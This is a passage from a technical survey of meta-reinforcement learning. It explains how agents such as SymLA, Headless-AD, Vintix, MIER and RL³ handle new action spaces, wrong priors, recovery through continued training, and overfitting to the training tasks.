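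### One learning rule for every connection

Hand-written reinforcement learning algorithms don't have this weakness and would learn just as well if someone shuffled their inputs before training began. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) traces this to backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which applies the same update formula to every weight. Learned Policy Gradient keeps this symmetry because it never receives raw observations. RL² has separate trained weights for each element of its hidden state, so the outer loop can build in assumptions about particular inputs and actions. If the first of two slot machines nearly always pays more in training, RL² can learn to pull it regardless of the rewards it receives.

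Kirsch and colleagues built the missing symmetry into a network with memory, which they call SymLA (symmetric learning agents). They start from a layer that connects every input to every output and replace each weight with a small recurrent network. All these small networks share the same trained parameters $\theta$, but each has its own memory $h_{ab}$, where $a$ is the input and $b$ is the output that it connects. At each step, they update their memories and exchange messages:

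$$h_{ab} \leftarrow f_\theta(h_{ab}, \overrightarrow{m}_a, \overleftarrow{m}_b, r), \qquad \overrightarrow{m}_b = \sum_a g_\theta(h_{ab}), \qquad \overleftarrow{m}_a = \sum_b g'_\theta(h_{ab}).$$

The observation enters on the input side, the previous action enters on the output side, and every small network receives the previous reward $r$. The forward messages determine the next action. The messages also feed back into the same layer, so the small networks can coordinate.

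A body with 17 inputs and 6 outputs would need 102 of these small networks, and one with 27 inputs and 8 outputs would need 216, but $\theta$ would be the same for both. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, because the messages are sums and the memories start from random values. The agent has to learn what each input means during the task.

The first test of new action spaces used slot machines with independent, uniformly distributed odds. The table gives SymLA's regret, the reward it lost over 100 pulls compared with always pulling the best arm. The last column is calculated from the distribution of the odds.

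| Tested on | Trained on 8 arms | Trained on 10 arms | Trained on 12 arms | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms | 12 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| 8 arms | 13 | 13 | 15 | 39 |
| 10 arms | 15 | 15 | 16 | 41 |
| 12 arms | 17 | 17 | 17 | 42 |

An agent trained on 8 arms did as well with 12 as one trained on 12. With 2 arms, however, the agent trained on 12 did slightly worse than random play, while one trained on 2 had a regret of only 4.2. Training on 2 arms alone produced a specialised strategy that generalised poorly to more arms. Symmetry lets the same rule run with any number of actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will work well.

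Kirsch and colleagues then trained SymLA and RL² on three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and tested them with the observations and actions shuffled. SymLA performed as well as before the shuffle, while RL² failed.

In the most ambitious test, which changed the whole environment, SymLA learned to reach targets in a grid world and then had to balance the pole. During meta-training, a random linear map turned the grid's observations into 16 numbers, with a new map for each agent lifetime. Moeini and colleagues describe similar random projections of observations and actions as a way of creating extra training tasks. SymLA's learning procedure transferred to the pole, but RL²'s did not. Kirsch and colleagues report rewards relative to a random policy, which is enough to show learning, but a comparison with an agent meta-trained on the pole would show how much the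 change of environment reduced performance.

### Random vectors in place of action labels

Algorithm Distillation, the transformer that imitates recorded learning histories, has a similar limitation because its last layer has one output per action. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) introduces Headless-AD, a version without that layer.

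Their method gives each available action a random vector $e_i$. The transformer first reads the vectors of all available actions, then the agent's history, in which these vectors stand for the actions it took. It outputs a vector $\hat{a}$ of the same length, and the probability of each action depends on how closely its vector matches:

$$P(a_i) = \frac{\exp(\hat{a}^{\top} e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat{a}^{\top} e_j)}.$$

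Training makes $\hat{a}$ more similar to the vector of the action in the recorded history and less similar to the vectors of the other actions. Every training step uses new random vectors, so the network can't attach a lasting meaning to any vector and has to learn from the history what each action does. At test time, the vectors stay the same throughout the task.

The vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the network can raise the probability of one action without also favouring another. This limits the number of actions to the number of dimensions, since a 64-dimensional space, for example, can contain at most 64 such vectors.

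Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and tested it on up to 50. It scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50, on a scale where random play scores 0 and Thompson sampling, a strong hand-designed strategy, scores 1. The score with 50 arms fell to 0.55 without the opening list of actions, or to 0.52 with random vectors that were not perpendicular.

They also used a version of Dark Room, the hidden-goal grid, in which each action is a sequence of three moves. The five basic moves (up, down, left, right and stay) give 125 sequences, 50 of which appeared in training. Headless-AD performed about equally well on the training actions, the same actions shuffled, 50 unseen actions, all 75 unseen actions and the full 125, with an average success rate of 87%. Algorithm Distillation did worse when the actions were shuffled or replaced, and could not run on the larger sets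 without retraining.

Sinii and colleagues also trained Algorithm Distillation on shuffled action sets, but this did not solve the problem. A transformer can in principle infer a new action order from its history, so the failure suggests that varied training data may not be enough when the architecture ties each output to one action.

The Dark Room result is weaker evidence of generalisation to actions with new kinds of effect, because an unseen action such as "up, up, left" combines moves that the agent already used as parts of other actions. The agent also always receives its coordinates, so the format of the observations does not change. SymLA can handle changes to both observations and actions, but Kirsch and colleagues, like Sinii and colleagues, tested only discrete actions, not motor commands.

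### The cost of ignoring order

A symmetric agent has to relearn the order of its inputs and actions in every task, even though knowing that order from earlier tasks is often useful. For example, a driver who has used hundreds of cars with the pedals in the same order should not have to test each pedal in the next one.

Kirsch and colleagues compared RL² with SymLA in a grid world with a heart worth +1 and a trap worth −1. RL² collected hearts from the start. SymLA began with rewards near zero and improved as it learned which object was which. Kirsch and colleagues expect a fully general learner to catch up with RL² given enough steps. When they swapped the two rewards, RL² kept collecting hearts and lost points, while SymLA learned the new values. The swap is equivalent to exchanging two groups of inputs, so the symmetry that handles shuffled sensors also handles this particular change of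 reward.

Which agent is better depends on how often such swaps occur and how long the agent has to learn. Suppose RL² averages 1 point per object in the familiar world and −1 in the swapped one, and SymLA averages 0.6 in both. If a fraction $q$ of the test worlds are swapped, RL² averages $1 - 2q$, so SymLA does better once $q$ exceeds 20%. A longer test would raise SymLA's average and lower this threshold. If the agent had only one or two episodes, assuming that the world is familiar would help more.

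In some tasks, the order carries little useful information. SymLA and RL² performed about equally well on the three control problems before the shuffle, and on two-armed bandits in which neither arm was better on average. Headless-AD beat versions of Algorithm Distillation trained specifically for the larger action sets. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the random vectors helped by making the training data more varied.

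Exploration is another drawback of Headless-AD, which tried an average of 57 actions in Dark Room, out of an average of 70 available. Trying that many actions is harmless in a small grid but could be dangerous on a real robot, and Sinii and colleagues warn that their agent might take harmful actions before learning what they do.

SymLA also needs much more computation. Each small network has $N = 16$ memory units in most experiments, and its cost per step grows with $N^2$. If a SymLA agent has as many small networks as an RL² agent has weights, it is about 256 times slower in training and testing. Kirsch and colleagues add that fewer networks may be enough in practice, since each network holds more information than a single weight.

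### Learning what an action does from examples

An agent can avoid much of this trial and error if someone shows it what the new actions do. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) tests this in CREATE, a physics puzzle where the agent places tools such as ramps, fans and trampolines to guide a ball to a goal. The agent chooses from a different set of tools in each episode.

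Before the task begins, a script launches a test ball at each tool 1,024 times and records its path. An encoder network summarises all of a tool's recordings in one vector $c_i$, which must contain enough information to help reconstruct each recording. The policy combines this vector with the current state $s$ to give the tool a score $f(c_i, s)$, and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding a tool requires only a new vector, so the network can handle any number of tools in any order.

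Two measures kept the policy from relying on only a few tools. Each training episode offered a random subset of the tools, and the training objective rewarded varied choices. Without the random subsets, performance rose on the training tools but fell on new ones.

Jain and colleagues trained a policy on about half of the 2,111 tools in CREATE. With tools it had never seen, the policy performed as well as an agent trained from scratch on those tools for about 3 million steps. An ordinary policy with a new output layer needed more than 1 million steps of fine-tuning on the new tools to reach the same level.

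Success declined gradually as the new tools became less like the training ones. In a harder test, the agent trained on classes such as ramps, trampolines and cannons and then had to use fans, conveyor belts and funnels. Performance dropped more, but the agent still solved a fair share of the puzzles.

The comparison with 3 million steps omits the recordings, each of which contains seven ball positions, for a total of 7,168 per tool. The recordings are reusable because they describe the tool and not the puzzle. The main result is zero-shot, so it is not evidence of transferability. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which Jain and colleagues continued training the policy on the new tools, and it improved quickly and soon levelled off at a high score.

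### Translating actions between tasks

Another approach takes a policy that works on one task and converts its actions for another. *Learning Action Translator for Meta Reinforcement Learning on Sparse-Reward Tasks* (Guo, Wu and Lee, 2022) trains a network $H$ to find the action on the target task that has the same effect as a given action on the source task.

They first train a model $F$ to predict the next state from the current state, the action and a vector $z$ that summarises the task. Given a recorded step on source task $j$, from state $s$ to $s'$ through action $a$, the translator proposes an action for target task $i$:

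$$\tilde{a} = H(s, a, z_j, z_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log F(s' \mid s, \tilde{a}, z_i).$$

The loss is low when the model predicts that the translated action will lead to the same next state as the original action. If the reward depends only on the states before and after a step, good translation also preserves returns. Guo and colleagues prove that the returns of the original and translated policies differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, where $d$ grows with the largest mismatch between their next-state distributions.

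In one test, a policy for pushing a cylinder with a robot arm scored 0 on a coffee mug without translation and 396 with it. For an ant with a disabled leg, translation raised the return from 56 to 208. Some mismatch is unavoidable for the ant, because no action can make the disabled leg push.

Guo and colleagues used the translator mainly to improve meta-training when rewards are rare. If the agent finds a good policy on one training task, translated versions of it can collect useful experience on the others. They tested this on half-cheetahs that differed in a motor property called armature. With rewards delivered only every 500 steps, translation raised the return on test tasks from 579 to 1,777. With rewards every 200 steps, the return was 2,252 with translation and 2,583 without, a difference they considered within the noise. At test time the agent used its ordinary policy, so the gain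 came from better training data.

All the tasks in these experiments had the same state and action formats. For bodies with different formats, Guo and colleagues add a second translator for states. They report successful transfer between half-cheetahs with two and three legs, which have different numbers of joints. This is the most direct evidence here that a policy for one body can control another with a different format. But the translators need data from both bodies, and the researchers moved one existing policy to a known target. They did not test whether a meta-trained agent could work out the translation for an unfamiliar body within a few episodes.

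### Vintix and bodies absent from training

Training one large model on many kinds of robot and control problem does not by itself solve the format problem. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) used Algorithm Distillation to train one transformer on 87 tasks from four domains: walking and other simple robots, Meta-World's arm, pairs of robot hands, and industrial control. They grouped tasks with the same input and output format. Each group has its own small encoder and decoder, and all groups share the transformer that connects the two. The model receives the group's identity but has to infer the task from its history.

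Unlike SymLA, this design preserves the meaning of every input. As a result, a body with a new format has no trained encoder or decoder.

Vintix performed nearly as well as the policies that supplied its training data when gravity changed by 10%, the surrounding fluid became thicker, or an industrial setting rose above its training range. On two tasks absent from training, it scored 47% for unlocking a door with the arm and 31% for opening a door inwards with two hands, where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of those policies. On other new tasks it did no better than random play, and sometimes worse. All these tests used formats seen in training.

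The successor, from Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, has 209 training tasks in ten domains and 46 held-out tasks. It learns to predict a good action from a shuffled collection of past steps, and can start with no experience or with a set of demonstrations. Its best held-out results, each with up to 2,500 steps of demonstration, came from these domains:

| Domain | What is new in the test | Score |
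|---|---|---|
| Driving | Road layouts | 102% |
| Control of physical systems | Systems, chosen where possible to share a format with training ones | 100% |
| Heating and cooling of buildings | Mixed weather, after training on hot and cool climates | 92% |
| Energy storage in buildings | Months of the year | 78% |

The model scored about as well without demonstrations as with them in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were the held-out families of ML45 and the two-handed tasks, which required new manipulation skills. Its higher scores with demonstrations in those two domains are evidence more of imitation than of learning from reward. Robustness may also account for much of the model's high scores on new roads, because it came close to 100% in its first episode on the training roads.

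One held-out task did have a new format. In hand-over, two robot hands pass an object between them, and no training task had the same number of inputs and outputs. The model had no encoder for it and could not run, so Polubarov and colleagues scored it 0 on this task. The 0 may barely have affected the published average for that domain, because the average discards the lowest quarter of results and hand-over was one of five tasks.

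Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that such models still cannot transfer to entirely unseen domains because they depend on input and output sizes. A shared format such as text would remove the need for separate encoders. Without one, someone has to build and train a new encoder and decoder before the model can act in an unfamiliar body.

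## Learned assumptions, and whether an agent can recover from wrong ones

Meta-training teaches an agent what kind of task to expect, so the agent can fail on a new task even when its network accepts the task's inputs. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made this idea precise for agents with memory, such as RL².

### The training distribution as a prior

The outer loop raises the network's average return over the training distribution. An agent that doesn't know its task can't achieve a higher average than the Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is the training distribution. A network that reached this maximum would behave as if it had the same prior, although nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for this: the network must be able to represent the Bayes-optimal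 solution, and training must find it.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long and small enough to solve exactly. Their recurrent networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal solutions. They could also translate a network's memory into the Bayes-optimal agent's running record and recover nearly the same outputs. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are equivalent evidence about a coin, but a network may store them differently.

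### A bandit with an unexpected third arm

Suppose an agent trains on slot machines with three arms. In half of the training tasks arm 1 pays out with probability 0.9, and in the other half arm 2 does. The other two arms pay out with probability 0.1, and each payout is worth 1. The Bayes-optimal agent starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half. If it pulls arm 1 and gets nothing, the odds that arm 1 is the good one change by a factor of

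$$\frac{P(\text{no payout} \mid \text{arm 1 is good})}{P(\text{no payout} \mid \text{arm 2 is good})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

The agent is now 90% sure of arm 2, so it pulls that next. If arm 2 also gives no reward, the probabilities return to one half each. The agent never has a reason to pull arm 3, which yields a reward of 0.1 under both possibilities and gives no information about which is true.

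At test time, only arm 3 pays out with probability 0.9. The agent alternates between arms 1 and 2, apart from short runs on one arm after a lucky payout. Each of these pulls pays out with probability 0.1, so the agent averages 10 rewards in 100 pulls, where the best possible average is 90. After those 100 pulls, it has seen about 45 failures on each of arms 1 and 2. This record is extremely improbable under both possibilities in the agent's prior, but Bayes' rule only compares possibilities that are in the prior. Forcing the agent to try arm 3 would not help either, because a payout there is equally likely under both possibilities.

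A learner with a flat prior gives each of the three arms a one-in-three chance of being the good one. A third learner knows nothing about the odds, so it pulls each arm five times and then stays with the best. Their expected rewards over 100 pulls are:

| Learner | Arm 1 or 2 is good | Arm 3 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal for the training tasks | 89.4 | 10 |
| Flat prior over the three arms | 88.8 | 88.8 |
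| Five pulls of each arm, then the best | 82 | 82 |

The narrow prior earns about 0.6 more than the flat one on familiar tasks and 79 less on the new one. The flat prior is therefore better on average if more than about 0.8% of tasks have a good third arm. A flat prior is easy to write down for a three-armed bandit, but *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a prior that would make pretraining useful across arbitrary tasks.

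Over a long enough trial, an agent can recover without a flat prior, provided it gives the truth some probability above zero. This condition is known informally as a "grain of truth". If the agent gave arm 3 one chance in a million, one failure on each of the other arms would multiply arm 3's odds against either of them by nine. After six failures on each, arm 3 would be the most likely candidate. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that this argument is of little use when the agent has only a few attempts.

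They prove a bound that applies to short trials as well. It concerns Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling. Using the wrong prior for $H$ pulls changes the expected reward by at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the arms' average payouts. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. In the example, $H = 100$ and $B = 0.8$, so the bound is $16{,}000 \cdot \mathrm{TV}$. If one test task in 10,000 had a good third arm, the average loss could be at most 1.6. If every test task did, the bound would be 16,000, which says nothing when the agent can lose only 80.

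Trained networks can fail in the same way. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019), a recurrent network learned to fit curves made from a limited set of frequencies. When a curve contained other frequencies, the network did not fit those frequencies at all. On the simpler problem of fitting straight-line relationships, its learning worsened only gradually outside the training range.

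### Testing the Bayesian reading

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (October 2026) applied a stricter test to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. Earlier theoretical work had shown that DPT performs posterior sampling if the network is expressive enough and has unlimited training data.

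Any posterior sampler must meet two conditions. First, its action probabilities can depend only on the parts of the record that affect the posterior. In a bandit with yes-or-no payouts, these are the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm, so the order of the pulls should make no difference. Second, its present action probabilities must equal the average of its later ones over the futures it predicts. If it predicts that, on average, it will be more likely to choose arm 2 after another 100 pulls than it is now, it fails this condition.

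To test the first condition, Chen and colleagues sorted each record by reward, or replaced an arm's rewards with others that had the same average, and compared the model's action probabilities before and after the change in 5,000 environments. To test the second, they built two variants of DPT that also predict rewards. All three models failed every test of the first condition, on three kinds of bandit. The two variants failed the second condition in all but two of the settings tested. A network redesigned to ignore order passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others.

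The models are not exact posterior samplers, but failing the statistical tests does not show how far they are from exact, because a test with 5,000 environments can detect very small differences. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, one variant earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling while choosing its actions with different probabilities. DPT learns by imitating optimal actions, so the results also may not carry over to RL², which learns from reward.

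The study therefore weakens the claim that these networks carry out Bayesian calculations internally. It weakens the prediction about arm 3 less, because that prediction depends only on the training reward, which never favours pulling arm 3 however the network combines its evidence.

### Consistency in theory

The three-armed agent would remain wrong however long it played. A consistent learning procedure would eventually correct itself on any task. Xiong and colleagues use this definition:

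$$\lim_{|\mathcal{D}| \to \infty} f(\mathcal{D}, x^*) \to y^* \quad \text{for all } x^*, y^* \text{ in the task}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data from the task, $x^*$ is a new input and $y^*$ is the correct output. In reinforcement learning, $f$ is often a policy, so $x^*$ is a state and $y^*$ is the best action. By this definition RL², PEARL and VariBAD are inconsistent, because nothing guarantees that a network with fixed weights will produce the correct output on an unfamiliar task. Researchers usually call MAML consistent because it continues to learn by gradient descent.

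Deep reinforcement learning meets the definition only loosely. The argument for MAML assumes unlimited data and a policy gradient that finds the best policy from any starting weights. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically lack this guarantee, and that the label depends on how well gradient descent works in practice.

Reinforcement learning agents also collect their own data, so a bad starting policy can slow learning. Suppose the trained policy starts by pulling arm 3 once in a thousand times and divides its other pulls equally. In a standard policy network, the gradient on arm 3's score is $p_3(r_3 - \bar{r})$, where $p_3$ is the probability of pulling arm 3, $r_3$ is its average payout and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. The gradient is 0.0008 for the trained policy and 0.18 for one that pulls all arms equally. The trained policy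 would recover eventually, but it starts learning about 220 times more slowly.

### Five tests of recovery

In 2021, Xiong and colleagues measured how much consistency helps in practice. They meta-trained MAML, RL² and VariBAD on one range of tasks and let each adapt to single tasks from another. On their consistency score, 1 means that an agent matched one of the same design that learned the test task from scratch, and 0 means that it did no better than an untrained network. Their consistency rate compares speed:

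$$c_{\text{rate}} = \frac{t_{\text{scratch}}}{t_{\text{meta}}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps an agent needs to come within about 2% of its own best return. A rate above 1 means that meta-training saved time, but only if the score is also high, because an agent can settle quickly on a bad policy.

They used five settings:

- **Navigation:** a point starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach a hidden goal on its edge. Training goals lie in one quarter of the circle and test goals in another. The reward is minus the distance to the goal.
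- **Sparse navigation:** the task is the same, but the reward is zero unless the point is close to the goal.
- **Cheetah speed:** the half-cheetah trains on one of six ranges of target speed between −3 and 3, and adapts to a speed from another range.
- **Speed to direction:** the half-cheetah trains on target speeds, then has to run as far as possible forwards or backwards.
- **Cheetah and ant:** an agent trains to run in a given direction with one body and adapts to the other. Zeros fill the inputs that the cheetah lacks.

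RL² and VariBAD normally adapt with fixed weights, so Xiong and colleagues also tested versions that kept updating all their weights by gradient descent on the test task. The limit on these updates ranged from 2 million steps for navigation and cheetah speed to 10 million for the change of body. The scores are averages over all pairs in which the training and test ranges differ, with three seeds.

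| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL² | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL² with gradient updates | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD with gradient updates | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD learned little or nothing on most of the new ranges. Their negative scores on navigation mean they did worse than an untrained network, which is what a wrong prior would produce. If an untrained agent stays near the centre, about one radius from any goal, then an agent that goes to the middle of its training quarter would score roughly −0.6, and one that goes to the familiar point nearest the goal would score about −0.05. RL² scored −0.49, close to the first figure,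 so it seems to have largely ignored the reward.

Gradient updates raised the scores of both methods in every setting. With these updates, VariBAD matched or beat MAML in all but the change of body. Xiong and colleagues suggest that VariBAD did better than RL² because it has separate networks for identifying the task and for acting.

Agents generally adapted better and faster when the new range was close to the old one. They transferred much more successfully from the ant body to the cheetah than from the cheetah to the ant. An agent trained on the cheetah has never used the ant's additional inputs and motors.

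### Rewards the agent never reaches

MAML scored 0.00 on sparse navigation because it never found the reward. After training on goals in one direction, it explored only a small area in that direction. The policy gradient multiplies each adjustment by the return that followed:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau_i),$$

where $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\pi(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the actions in it. If every return is zero, so is the gradient. Xiong and colleagues found that MAML's gradients stayed at zero throughout adaptation, for which the budget was 5 million steps, or 50,000 episodes. More data would not have helped, because the policy that collected it never changed.

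With fixed weights, a VariBAD agent trained on goals to the left followed the same leftward path in every episode. Once gradient updates began, it wandered and sometimes found a goal on the right. The updates changed its behaviour even without any reward, because its encoder was still learning to predict transitions and its estimates of future reward were changing. This exploration was a side effect of the updates, which may be why VariBAD scored only 0.29.

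In other settings, repeated failures can push a policy-gradient learner towards new behaviour. According to *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), failed attempts may not reliably have this effect on a model that learns only from the attempts and rewards in its context.

### Continuing to train

Continued gradient updates are the simplest remedy, and Xiong and colleagues recommend them as a baseline for any study of out-of-distribution adaptation. However, someone has to decide when to start them. Updating on every task avoids this decision, but it sometimes caused a dip in VariBAD's performance on familiar tasks, especially in sparse navigation. The updates also need to change the policy, whereas METTA's gradient updates at test time change only its memory.

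When many new tasks come from the same source, an agent can instead resume meta-training on a sample of them. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to adapt to cities in one country and then moves to another. They compared agents that resumed meta-training with agents that meta-trained from scratch on the new range of tasks. By this measure, VariBAD scored 0.99 on navigation, 0.79 on sparse navigation and 1.05 on cheetah speed. MAML still scored about zero on sparse navigation. For navigation with informative rewards, no method learned the new range faster by resuming meta-training than by starting from scratch.

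### Learning a model and relabelling old experience

Continued training needs millions of steps on the test task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* presents MIER, which replaces most of these steps with predictions from a model of the task. This is possible because ordinary supervised learning can train the model on any recorded data, whereas a policy gradient needs fresh episodes from the current policy.

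MIER's model predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a short context vector $\phi$. On a new task, the agent collects a little data and adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent to make the model's predictions more accurate:

$$\phi_{\mathcal{M}} = \phi - \alpha \nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat{p}(s', r \mid s, a; \theta, \phi)\big].$$

The policy takes the adjusted vector as an input, which is enough for familiar tasks. On an unfamiliar task, the model can keep improving, but the policy may not have been trained on any vector like the one it receives. Adapting the context alone is therefore not consistent.

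The second step, experience relabelling, trains the policy further. MIER takes states recorded during meta-training, has the policy choose an action in each, and uses the adapted model to predict what would happen next. The policy then trains on these predicted transitions with a standard algorithm. Each prediction covers only one step from a real state, so errors do not build up over a long simulated episode.

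MIER needed just 200 steps (one episode) on each new cheetah speed and 400 steps on the other out-of-distribution tasks. After training on speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, it did better than earlier methods at 2.5 to 3 metres per second. It also led by a wide margin when an ant trained on directions from three quarters of a circle had to run in directions from the remaining quarter.

Other tests reversed the commands to some of a robot's joints. One joint always worked normally during meta-training but was reversed in every test. On the cheetah, MIER beat earlier methods even without relabelling, and relabelling raised its return further. On the ant, MIER without relabelling did about as well as PEARL, so its advantage there came from relabelling. These results come from three seeds. In the finer comparisons on cheetah speed and ant direction, all methods did worse as tasks moved further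 from the training range.

Relabelling works only if the new task shares its state and action formats with the old ones, because MIER reuses their recorded states. The model also has to learn the new reward from a few hundred steps. If the agent received only zero rewards in sparse navigation, the model would learn to predict zeros, and the relabelled experience would be no more useful than MAML's real episodes.

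Later methods have also used learned models for unfamiliar tasks. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trained agents on lower target speeds and directions and tested them on higher ones, where its method consistently beat the alternatives. The paper attributes this to a world model that captures what the tasks share, such as the mechanics of running. On out-of-distribution tasks, MetaSTAR, from Qian and colleagues, reached most of its return within the first episode and then levelled off. This suggests quick identification of the task more than continued learning.

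### Adding ordinary value estimates

Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2025), in *RL³*, keep the network's weights fixed and give it better information. Their agent is an RL² agent with a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm running inside it. On each new task, this inner algorithm starts afresh and estimates the value of every action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

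An action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The network receives estimates of these values, its usual history, and a count of how often it has tried each action.

The action-value estimates don't depend on the training distribution. With enough exploration they become correct on any task, and the action with the highest estimate is then the best one. They also summarise a long history in a few numbers. The network can learn to rely on its history early in a trial, when the estimates are poor, and on the estimates later.

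Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with a transformer version of RL² on three kinds of problem. They trained three seeds and reported the median seed's results on 1,000 tasks. On five-armed bandits with an unfamiliar distribution of odds, RL³ earned 434.9 in 500 pulls and RL² 430.2, a small difference given the standard errors of 2.8. On random decision problems with ten states, the two performed similarly with budgets of up to 500 steps. With longer budgets, RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

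The largest gains came in grid mazes with obstacles, slippery tiles and dangerous tiles. Bhatia and colleagues changed the mazes in five ways, such as adding obstacles or placing the goal only in corners, and RL³ did better than RL² each time. When moves no longer slipped at random, both agents improved, and RL³'s improvement was 80% larger than RL²'s. Value estimates become accurate faster in a predictable maze. When the mazes had more slippery tiles, both agents lost about the same number of points.

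But RL³ does not solve the exploration problem. If it were trained on the three-armed machines above, arm 3 would never be worth pulling in training, so the network could still learn to ignore it. The value estimates for arms 1 and 2 would be low, but nothing would force the network to try arm 3 in response. The method also works only with discrete states so far, and it took about twice as much computation as RL² on the larger mazes. Grouping neighbouring cells cut the extra computation to 10% and kept most of the benefit.

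*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds value estimates to an agent's history, but its transformer predicts them. These predictions depend on training, so they may fail on unfamiliar tasks in the same way as the policy, whereas RL³ computes its estimates from the new task alone.

### Whether slow recovery counts as useful transfer

An agent that needs as much practice to recover as an untrained one needs to learn the task has gained nothing from meta-training. The consistency score cannot detect this, because an untrained network that learns the task from scratch scores 1 by definition. MAML's 0.99 on cheetah speeds shows that meta-training did no lasting harm, but not that it helped. MAML also had up to 2 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, to adapt to each test task, on top of 10 million steps of meta-training. On navigation with informative rewards, RL²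 and VariBAD with gradient updates mostly had consistency rates below 1, which means they usually learned more slowly than they would have from scratch.

In other cases, meta-training did save time. In the cheetah speed tasks, agents tended to learn a new speed faster than agents trained from scratch when that speed was closer to the training range than to zero. An agent trained on speeds from 1 to 2 would have a head start on speeds from 2 to 3, but not from −1 to 0. MIER's 200 to 400 steps are stronger evidence of useful transfer, because its model and stored experience replaced most of the practice that continued training requires.

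Slow recovery can also be a useful safeguard. Lower bounds on learning imply that no agent can be quick on every possible task, so an agent specialised for familiar tasks will be slow on some others. If it can still recover on those tasks in about the time an agent learning from scratch would take, specialising has done little harm. RL² with fixed weights lacks this safeguard, and so does MAML when it cannot find the reward.

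Whether meta-training reduces the total number of training steps depends on how many tasks the agent will face. If a consistency rate of 2 reduces the practice needed per task from 2 million steps to 1 million, it takes ten tasks to save the 10 million steps used for meta-training.

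## How the number and variety of training tasks limit transfer

An agent that trains on only a few tasks can earn high returns without learning to learn. It only has to recognise which of those tasks it faces and repeat a solution stored in its weights. This task-level overfitting can make the agent fail even on new tasks from the training distribution.

### Recognising tasks instead of learning them

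Suppose an agent in Dark Room, the hidden-goal grid, starts in one corner of a ten-by-ten room and trains on only four goals, one in each corner. It can solve all four tasks by walking along the walls from corner to corner until it finds the reward. This walk covers 28 of the 100 cells, so the agent will find a new goal placed in a random cell only 28% of the time. More training goals would force it to search more widely. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses 80 of the 100 possible goals in a room of this size for training and the other 20 for testing. An agent that searches 80 scattered cells will pass through many of the other 20 on its way.

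Returns on the training tasks cannot reveal this problem. Researchers detect it by comparing them with returns on fresh tasks from the same distribution. Any further loss on out-of-distribution tasks is a separate quantity:

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{OOD}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{overfitting gap}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{fresh}} - J_{\text{OOD}})}_{\text{shift loss}}.$$

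Each $J$ is an average return. In the example, the overfitting gap is 72 percentage points of success. If the room then grew to 12 by 12 cells, any additional drop would be shift loss. More tasks from the same generator should close the overfitting gap, but they may not reduce the shift loss.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the effects of the number and variety of training tasks in transformers that learn from examples in their input, without reinforcement learning. It trained 480 models, varying the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and, independently, how widely the tasks were spread. Models trained on too few tasks did poorly both inside and outside the training distribution. Models trained on many similar tasks did well on new tasks from the training distribution but poorly on tasks outside it. Only models trained on many widely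 spread tasks did well on both. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that transformers consistently move from memorising to generalising as task diversity increases.

### Ten thousand levels of a video game

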